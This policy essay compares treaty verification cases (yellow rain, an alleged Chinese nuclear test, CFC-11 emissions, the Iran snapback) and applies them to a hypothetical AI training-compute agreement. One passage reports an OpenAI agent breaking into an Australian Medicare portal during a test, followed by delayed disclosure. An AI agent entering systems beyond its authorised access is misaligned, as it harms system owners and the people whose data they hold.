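In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies had used poison weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell in drops, after which people sickened and died. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. If the accusation was correct, the Soviet Union had violated the 1972 treaty banning biological and toxin weapons. The following year the US government attributed more than 10,000 deaths to chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but the Soviet Union denied all the allegations.

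The refugees' accounts and the laboratory result supported each other less than they seemed to. Nearly all the positive results came from one laboratory, and British and US Army scientists who tested many more samples could not confirm them. Moulds that make these toxins also grow naturally, so a positive result meant little without comparable leaves from places where nobody had reported an attack. Investigators had collected few such leaves, so the US government did not know its false-alarm rate.

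Scientists then found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to help the poison reach people's lungs. The biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley had a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from local plants and had lost its protein, as pollen does when bees digest it. In Thailand, the two men watched swarms of wild honeybees release showers of yellow droppings. Starting in 1983, a US team rechecked the refugees' accounts and found them much less reliable than earlier interviewers had thought.

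The bee explanation accounts well for the spots. It does not rule out attacks on the Hmong, who were fleeing a real war, and some researchers still argue that it cannot explain all the reported illness. The United States never withdrew the charge. Still, Haig alleged toxin warfare with far more certainty than the evidence supported.

The cutoff rule would have supported a quieter response. Even a low probability of poison attacks on villages would have justified sending doctors, collecting comparison samples and pressing for access. Publicly accusing the Soviet Union of toxin warfare was a more serious step, because a government finds it hard to retract such a charge and tends to explain away new findings that contradict it. Supporters of new American chemical weapons also cited yellow rain as a reason to build them, which was part of the harm the accusation did if it was wrong.

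### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to the official text (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. He offered no evidence in the speech. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that in 2019 the State Department had only expressed "concerns" and described what China had "probably" done.

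Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He also ruled out mining and called the data "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

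Specialists were less sure. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found the pattern of seismic waves consistent with an explosion. But its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event was still possible. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

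The CTBTO, which operates the worldwide monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reported on the day of DiNanno's speech that it had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test. On 17 February its head, Robert Floyd, added in a CTBTO (2026) statement that the network had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. Floyd concluded that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The coordinates he gave for the events lie nearly 60 kilometres apart. Estimated locations for such faint events are uncertain, but two separate events would fit poorly with Yeaw's account of a single explosion.

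China relied on the first answer. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song argued that the monitoring results proved the accusation "completely groundless", and he accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The results did not prove that, because a network that reliably identifies explosions above 500 tonnes can miss one of 50 tonnes. After Yeaw's talk, China's embassy in Washington repeated the denial in similar terms but did not explain the two tremors.

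Li's suspicion about motive had some basis, since President Donald Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. But the accusation could still be true even if Li was right about the motive.

Decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal by exploding a device in a large cavity, makes the American case possible but also harder to test. Dando estimated that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT for an ordinary explosion, but that a device in such a cavity might have yielded hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which put the greatest recorded reduction in the signal at a factor of 70, in salt, and expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. The earlier Chinese tests took place in granite and other rock, but Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery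 Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as built into a salt lake and geologically suitable for decoupling. In either setting, a well-hidden test would produce a faint signal, but so would a small earthquake or a quarry blast, so the faintness does not favour the accusation.

The number of ordinary tremors in the region matters for the same reason as the 1,900 lawful computations in the example. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June for faint signals resembling those of known earlier events. The search found 30 small events across an area several hundred kilometres wide, only one of which was in the official catalogue. Twelve fell on 22 June. Most occurred during the same part of the day, which suggested mining and other industry. Analysts had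 not yet checked these automatic results, and many of the events were far from the test site, so they do not explain the tremor at 9:18. However, they show that small seismic events are not unusual in the region.

Satellite images did not settle the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They cautioned that a test might have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or left nothing visible from above. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM 2026) infers high confidence from the fact that authorised members of Congress have not disputed the assessments, some of which date from the previous administration. Their silence is a reason to take the charge seriously, but it is weak evidence because they are not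 allowed to discuss secrets. The institute considers the dispute hard to resolve objectively after so many years without an inspection.

Even proof of an explosion would not settle whether a state had violated the treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and Liang says its negotiators understood this to include any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez maintain that the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear explosion, and that a safety experiment might have produced a nuclear yield by accident. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it is not yet in force. As signatories, they must not defeat its object and purpose in the meantime, but neither can invoke Article 60 to suspend it until it is in force. The treaty's on-site inspections, which might have settled in 2020 whether an explosion had occurred,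 were also unavailable because it was not in force.

On the public evidence, a test is likely enough to justify questions but too uncertain to justify a grave or irreversible response. The two governments have since discussed some of the lighter options. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration has held quiet talks with China. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that American officials proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments. In October, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that the two countries had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, which one source said was China's idea.

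The United States is also trying to improve its own monitoring. On 30 September it set off a large chemical explosion underground to learn how to detect small nuclear ones (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Steps like these do little harm if China is innocent, and future visits and sensors could make the next alarm easier to interpret.

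Resuming American nuclear tests, by contrast, would do serious harm if the accusation is false and might do little good even if it is true. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China only 45, by NPR's count, so Chinese scientists would learn more from each new test if both countries started again.

### Three inspections or seven

The same problem of small tremors had helped to defeat a complete test ban in 1963. Each side would have needed to inspect some sites on the other's territory to resolve doubtful cases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Moscow feared that inspectors would spy.

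The extra four inspections would have improved the chance of finding a secret test. Suppose that seismologists could not explain 70 events in a year and that inspectors chose among them at random. If one event was a secret test, three inspections would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 38 and 68 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But the calculation cannot show whether a 38 per cent risk of exposure would deter a government from cheating, or whether 68 per cent would satisfy the Senate.

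Daley points out that each number reflected a government's judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a scientific finding. He draws on Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of the politics of nuclear verification that monitoring capability alone does not determine whether verification is adequate. Instruments have known limits and false alarms have measurable rates, so science can rule out some claims, but politicians choose among the rest. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the Soviets could easily build large cavities to muffle explosions, and treated any chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard the cavities would be to build and how badly a violator would suffer if caught.

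Gallagher's argument also applies to the cutoff rule, because *B* and *C* are political judgments too. Some gaps in verification are real and negotiators can close them, so not every demand for better verification is a pretext. But opponents can always imagine another way to cheat. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying can lead a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the doubt prompts demands for more intrusive access. Negotiators can limit this by agreeing in advance on the size of violation that monitoring must detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

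The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a number of inspections between three and seven. The treaty they signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections, and both countries moved their testing underground. American officials had worried that three inspections might miss an occasional secret Soviet test. Without a ban, both countries could lawfully carry out as many underground tests as they liked, and the United States continued until 1992.

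## What if the violator is a company, or cannot be identified?

Governments conduct nuclear tests, but companies carry out most of the largest AI training runs. A company is not a party to a treaty, so it cannot breach one. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, an injured government can suspend or end the reference agreement only if the other state is in breach. So the injured government must show either that the company was acting for that state or that the state failed in a duty of its own.

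### When a company's act is the state's act

The International Law Commission adopted general rules on this question in 2001, and the text is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. As a rule, a state does not answer for what private people and firms do. The main exceptions are these:

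| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | An example from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | National and local state organs | A military laboratory trains the model |
| 5 | A body exercising governmental authority that the law has given it | A private firm that licenses training runs for the government approves an unlawful one |
| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry hires a company to carry out the run |
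| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government publicly takes over a run that a company started |

Article 8 is likely to cause the most trouble, because governments support AI companies in many ways without giving them orders. In the International Law Commission's wording, the company must be "in fact acting on" the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Owning the company is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for financing, training and arming the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but not for the contras' abuses, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. By the same reasoning, a government could subsidise a company's chips and buy a third of its shares without becoming responsible for a run it did not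 direct.

A government that was not initially responsible for a company's violation could become responsible by endorsing it afterwards. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice found no proof that they were acting for Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, which made it an act of the Iranian state. A government that discovered an unlawful training run and told the company to finish it would be in much the same position.

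### When a state fails to stop a company

According to the International Law Commission, a state can also break international law by failing to do something it has a duty to do. Albania did this when it failed to warn British ships in the Corfu Channel, and Serbia did it when it failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

In the Serbian case, the court explained that a state with a duty to prevent something must use the means reasonably available to it, but need not succeed. How much it must do depends on its influence over the people concerned. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Lawyers call this kind of obligation due diligence.

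Negotiators can choose a stricter rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their countries' activities in space even when companies carry them out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires each government to *ensure* that national production of certain chemicals does not exceed a limit. For most uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that limit is now zero. A secret factory's output counts toward the national total even if no official knows about it.

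### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam, and the Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was probably producing it again.

Scientists measured CFC-11 at remote stations around the world. Its concentration depends on how much enters the air and how much breaks down in the stratosphere, so they could work out emissions from the concentration and the rate of breakdown. The concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then about half as fast. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, the scientists estimated emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year in the earlier period and 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016. Annual emissions had therefore risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although governments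 had reported almost no production since 2006.

Changes in air circulation could have produced part of this result. When Montzka and colleagues used more detailed models, they found that the true increase might be as little as half the first estimate. But circulation alone could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent. This growth pointed to a source in the north. CFC-11 concentrations at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had also begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

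The scientists considered whether the source could be old foam, which leaks CFC-11 for decades. The leakage rate would have had to double in fifteen years, which they thought improbable. That left unreported new production. Dialogue Earth reported that the Protocol's technical panel also considered this the most likely explanation, but did not say who was responsible.

A year later Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed the search in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, close enough to catch plumes of polluted air before they dispersed, and traced the plumes back with computer models of the wind. They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong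 and Hebei.

This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest had no identified source, because much of Asia, Africa and South America had no station close enough to detect one. The method also could not identify a factory or its owner. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the study could not even determine which industry was responsible.

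### Eighteen companies and three hidden plants

After the 2018 paper appeared, undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, identified 18 Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make foam. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how they bought and tested samples. The group thought manufacturers had gone back to the banned gas because China was phasing out its legal replacement, which had become expensive.

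The group estimated China's emissions at between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes a year, within the range that Montzka and colleagues had given for the global increase. Because the group already knew that range, the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would have been. The group's samples are better evidence, because they showed CFC-11 in the foam ingredients themselves and did not depend on an atmospheric model.

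China at first rejected the accusation. According to Yang, who watched the July 2018 meeting where the group distributed its report, the Chinese delegation complained of "baseless accusations" and illegal methods of collecting evidence. It said the authorities had followed up on 19 companies, found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, were still investigating another nine, and were awaiting test results from the last. By November, China was describing its monitoring system as "extremely weak".

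UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives China's own account of what it found. In 2018 officials destroyed two illegal plants, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop, and in 2019 they destroyed a third in an idle part of a resin factory. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in the first campaign and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, roughly $200,000. The government bought portable detectors and stationed officials at all 16 plants that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Ten chemical companies jointly set up a hotline and a reward fund for informers.

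Officials found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three plants. Most of the gas stays in the foam for years, so production must have been much larger than emissions, and the Environmental Investigation Agency estimated it at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. The 43 tonnes were only what was on site when the inspectors arrived, but three small workshops could hardly have produced tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Yang takes the small scale of the plants as a sign that there was no widespread return to CFC production. The atmospheric measurements suggest instead that the inspectors missed most of the production, or that it had already stopped.

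None of this evidence shows that the Chinese government ordered the production, so the factories' conduct was probably not attributable to China under Article 8. But if local inspectors knowingly ignored a plant, their conduct would be attributable to China, because Article 4 covers local officials. Under the Protocol's strict rule, however, China exceeded its limit as soon as an illegal plant on its territory made CFC-11 for sale as a foam ingredient.

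### A procedure that avoids blame

The Montreal Protocol has a procedure for such cases, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*. A government with concerns about another can write to the secretariat with supporting information, and the secretariat sends the accused government a copy within two weeks. The secretariat can also raise a problem itself, and a government that cannot comply may report its own failure. A committee of ten parties then seeks what the procedure calls an amicable solution and reports to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do.

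The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* gives the meeting three options. The meeting can provide help, including money, training and technology. It can also issue a caution or, in accordance with the general law on suspending treaties, suspend some of the violator's rights under the Protocol, including rights to trade in controlled chemicals and to receive funding. The list is milder than Article 60 because a violator can lose particular benefits while remaining bound by every limit.

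These measures matter especially to developing countries, because richer countries pay for much of their transition through the Multilateral Fund. By 2005 the fund had approved more than $623 million for China, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/30*. In that decision, the parties said China's 2004 consumption of some other CFCs put it in potential non-compliance, and asked it for a plan of action.

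They did not do the same over CFC-11. In November 2018 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* expressed "serious concern" about the emissions and asked for a scientific report, without naming a country. A year later, the Environmental Investigation Agency (2019) reported that the parties disagreed about whether to review the Protocol's institutions or focus on accountability and unanswered questions about illegal production. No formal finding against China followed. Yang concludes that China's energetic response allowed it to avoid "formal attribution and penalty".

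The contrast with 2005 is uncomfortable because the procedure works mainly from the figures that governments report each year. A government that reports an excess can therefore be named in a formal decision, while one that reports nothing because its factories are hidden may escape. That gives governments little reason to look hard for illegal producers.

### Did the gentle approach work?

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, and returned to roughly their level before 2013. In eastern China they fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to 5,000 in 2019. If this continues, the ozone layer's recovery probably won't be seriously delayed, although foam made with illegal CFC-11 will keep leaking the gas for decades.

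It is less clear that the procedure deserves the credit. China changed its position after scientists outside the Protocol had published measurements and outside campaigners had named companies. China also faced some financial pressure. Yang quotes a record of the July 2018 meeting in which Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. Emissions of two related chemicals had started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production in eastern China was declining in 2017 and 2018, partly before the first crackdown.

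Still, a formal accusation might have made matters worse. In July 2018 the evidence pointed to eastern Asia and a group of foam companies. A government accused of violating the treaty would have had good reason to dispute how much of the emissions came from its territory, which was still uncertain. By not insisting on an admission, the other parties made it easier for China to open its factories to inspection and invite its critics to Beijing. The approach may also have influenced producers whom nobody had identified. Eastern China accounted for only about 60 per cent of the global fall in emissions in 2019, with an uncertainty of 30 percentage points either way, so illegal production may have stopped elsewhere too.

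The drawback was that the parties never established how much CFC-11 Chinese factories had made, who had bought it or what local officials had known. Stopping the emissions mattered more for the ozone layer than answering these questions. The answers may matter more in an arms-control agreement, because each side needs to know whether the other government was involved before it can decide whether to trust it again.

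### A run the government did not order

Suppose an American company carries out an undeclared run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and officials in Washington learn of it only after it has finished. The reference agreement requires each state to declare such runs, and the United States itself failed to declare this one. China therefore does not have to prove that the company was acting for the United States.

The United States would reply that it could not declare a run it did not know about. Whether that is a defence depends on the agreement's wording. If each government must *ensure* that no undeclared run takes place, not knowing is no defence. If each government must only take appropriate measures, the United States may have complied, provided it had sensible reporting rules and enforced them.

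The strict rule could put a conscientious government in breach of an essential provision because of one dishonest company, and on the literal reading of Article 60 that breach would be material. The looser rule would tempt a government to leave forbidden work to private firms and avoid asking what they were doing. A sensible compromise would treat every undeclared run as a breach, so that the duty to correct it arises at once, but judge its seriousness by what officials knew and how they reacted.

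An incident in Australia shows how long officials may take to find out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending in an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

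| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security reports | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency that runs Medicare confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

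OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. It explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it would have been better to give people partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

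The break-in was an accident that OpenAI did not notice for weeks, but a company that runs a hundred thousand chips for twelve days knows from the start that it is doing so. The 29 days are therefore the more relevant delay. The illustrative cluster described earlier could complete two forbidden runs in that time, and the company would have no victim to notify.

Reporting can be much faster. Kwon said that OpenAI had since begun monitoring training in real time and had told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Australia is considering making such reports compulsory. An AI agreement could require each government to impose a similar duty on its companies, and treat a government as informed from when the company should have reported. Otherwise a government could delay its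 own responsibility by ensuring that it learned of violations late.

### A run divided among several countries

Suppose a company divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among data centres in the United States and two countries outside the agreement. Each site performs 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the compute limit. If the agreement counts each site separately, nobody has violated it. If it counts the whole run, the inspectors need evidence that the three computations belong together, such as records of the data passing between the sites.

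The agreement also has to specify which state is responsible for a company's total computation. This could be the state where the company has its headquarters or the one where most of the computation takes place. Without such a rule, the United States could argue that it had to declare only the computation on its own territory.

The general law would do little to fill the gap. If Washington directed the run, it would be responsible wherever the chips were. A state can also be responsible for directing another state's violation or, under Article 16 of the 2001 articles, for knowingly helping with one. But for directing, the act must be one that would be unlawful "if committed by that State", as the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act* sets out. The same condition applies to helping. The two host countries never accepted the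 compute limit, so they could lend their data centres without breaking any rule.

In the hardest case, someone releases a model that must have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and nobody can establish where it was trained. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could treat unexplained CFC-11 as a shared problem because almost 200 governments belonged to it and any of them might have been the source. The reference agreement has only two parties. Each knows whether it ordered the run, and if it did not, it will suspect the other, even though a company in a third country may have trained the model.

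## Who decides that a breach has occurred?

If the two governments in the reference agreement blamed each other for a model of unknown origin, each would decide for itself whether the other was in breach, as is usual under Article 60. Some agreements instead let a treaty body vote on whether a state has complied. In a few, a complaint automatically triggers a penalty unless a body votes to stop it.

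The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme has involved all three arrangements, and in November 2026 governments still disagreed about whether the automatic one had worked.

### A vote in Vienna

As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors gather the facts, and the agency's director general reports them to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member governments decide, by a simple majority of those voting, whether the facts amount to "non-compliance". No government has a veto.

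A finding of non-compliance matters mainly because it can bring a case before the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The finding does not declare a material breach or release anyone from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's statute provides that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Council, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In practice the Board votes separately on the finding and the report, and it chooses when to hold the second vote. It first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the case to the Council the following February. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

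The Board made its second finding on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board said Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at places it had never declared. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites.

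The Board did not report this finding to the Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. ABP Live reports that the Board had put off the step at three earlier meetings. Waiting left room for diplomacy, but a procedure that takes seven years to investigate and another year to forward the result cannot stop anything that happens quickly.

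The IAEA Board's votes on Iran partly follow alliances, and Iran calls the resolutions political, but the members were voting on reports from inspectors who work for all of them. The United States had no reports from shared inspectors to support its accusation that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty.

The inspectors' reports also limit what a vote can establish. In November 2026 the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, but it has not found that Iran diverted any of it. A majority of the Board can declare that Iran has failed to cooperate, but a vote cannot supply the missing information.

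A vote may even reduce inspectors' access. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another critical resolution. Both dates appear in the agency report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The bombing had already done far more than the Board to end cooperation, so the resolution may only have given Iran an occasion to withdraw.

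### A penalty that needs no majority

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, together with the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment, and the others lifted sanctions. The plan was a political commitment, not a treaty, so Article 60 did not govern it. The Security Council gave parts of it legal force in Resolution 2231.

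The Western governments were worried about what would happen if Iran accepted the relief and then cheated. Restoring UN sanctions in the ordinary way would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators solved this by reversing the question put to the Council. The plan, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), sets out these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
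|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Joint Commission of all the participants tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days |
| 2 | Foreign ministers take it up, a three-member advisory board gives a non-binding opinion, or both | 15 days |
| 3 | The Joint Commission considers the advisory board's opinion | 5 days |
| 4 | A complainant that is still dissatisfied may stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both | No limit |
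| 5 | The Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief | 30 days |

If the Council does not adopt that resolution within the thirty days, the old sanctions return (the "snapback"). A resolution to continue the relief needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If France is the complainant, it can restore the sanctions alone, because it is a permanent member and can veto the resolution. Iran's friends, Russia and China, cannot use their vetoes to keep the sanctions from returning, because blocking the resolution also restores them.

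The complainant can proceed to step 4 only if it "deems" the problem "significant non-performance", but it can make that judgment whatever the advisory board or the other participants think. This power to decide matters more than the lack of a definition of "significant". The first three steps therefore delay a government from acting on its own judgment by up to 35 days, or longer if the participants agree to extend them, but do not replace that judgment with anyone else's.

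The remedy was also unequal. Iran could complain and, if dissatisfied, stop keeping its own promises, but a notice from Iran to the Council could only have restored sanctions against Iran. The snapback would restore every provision of six earlier resolutions at once, so the Council could not use it to impose a smaller penalty for a small violation. Iran had stated in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing, so using the snapback would probably end the agreement it was meant to protect.

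### Who may pull the trigger?

The United States and Iran each decided for themselves what the other's conduct excused. President Trump took the United States out of the plan in May 2018 without using the dispute process, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within its limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits in stages, claiming that the plan entitled it to respond. The Europeans objected that a party must first go through the formal process, and Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* finds that the plan's text appears to support them.

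Britain, France and Germany formally opened the JCPOA's dispute resolution process against Iran on 14 January 2020. Within three weeks, the period for discussion had been extended indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The Europeans still hoped to save the plan, and the short deadlines had no effect while nobody wanted to reach the end of the process.

In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran by notifying the Security Council of Iran's significant non-performance, although it had left the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) two years earlier. American lawyers argued that the United States still counted as a "JCPOA participant" because paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 lists it by name. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the notice. The resolution required the Council's president to put the question to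 a vote if no member did, but Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, declined to act, citing the lack of agreement. In September the United States announced that UN sanctions were back, but almost every other government acted as if they were not. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The American argument was clever but weak, since a state that has announced the end of its participation is not a participant in any ordinary sense. But no one ruled on the argument. The attempt to misuse the automatic procedure failed because the governments and officials needed to carry it out refused to treat it as having started.

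Resolution 2231 and its snapback mechanism were due to expire on 18 October 2025, so Britain, France and Germany had to give notice at least thirty days earlier. Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the cap, and inspectors could not see its stockpile. The three governments notified the Council on 28 August. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not reach a deal. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 28 September, at least in the view of the governments that had voted against continuing the relief.

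Those votes give the snapback more legitimacy than its design required. A single British or French veto would have been enough to end the sanctions relief, but the proposal to continue it fell well short of the nine votes it needed.

### Did the sanctions come back?

Russia and China say the old UN sanctions on Iran did not come back into force. In a United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate argues that the old sanctions resolutions lost their force in 2015 and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Neither point is enough on its own, because paragraph 12 of Resolution 2231 expressly revives the old resolutions after a failed vote, and paragraph 9 cancels the expiry if that has happened. If the Europeans' notice was valid, Resolution 2231 did not expire as Russia describes.

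The serious objection is therefore to the notice. Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports Iran's argument that the three governments lacked standing to complain because they had broken their own commitments. The principle is respectable, and it counted against Hungary in the dispute over the Danube dams. The Europeans had struggled to deliver the promised trade after the American exit, and in October 2023 they kept some sanctions that the plan required them to lift, saying that Iran's violations justified this.

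There is also some doubt about whether Britain, France and Germany had exhausted the dispute process, since the discussion opened in 2020 had no end date. The plan requires a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that process. But paragraph 11 of the resolution, which is legally binding, requires only notice from a "JCPOA participant State" that "believes" there has been significant non-performance. It does not require the complainant to have kept its own commitments. The three countries had never left the plan, so they have the better case on the text.

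Most Council members regard its sanctions committee as restored, and they have the better case, but that has not been enough to make the system work. The committee needs a chair, and its reports need consensus. China and Russia have not agreed to a chair or a report. In March 2026 the United States, as president of the Council, filled in as chair and drafted a report on the committee's first six months. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee had held no meetings but had considered nine requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets. China and Russia objected to the draft, so the Council had no agreed report to discuss when it met in public.

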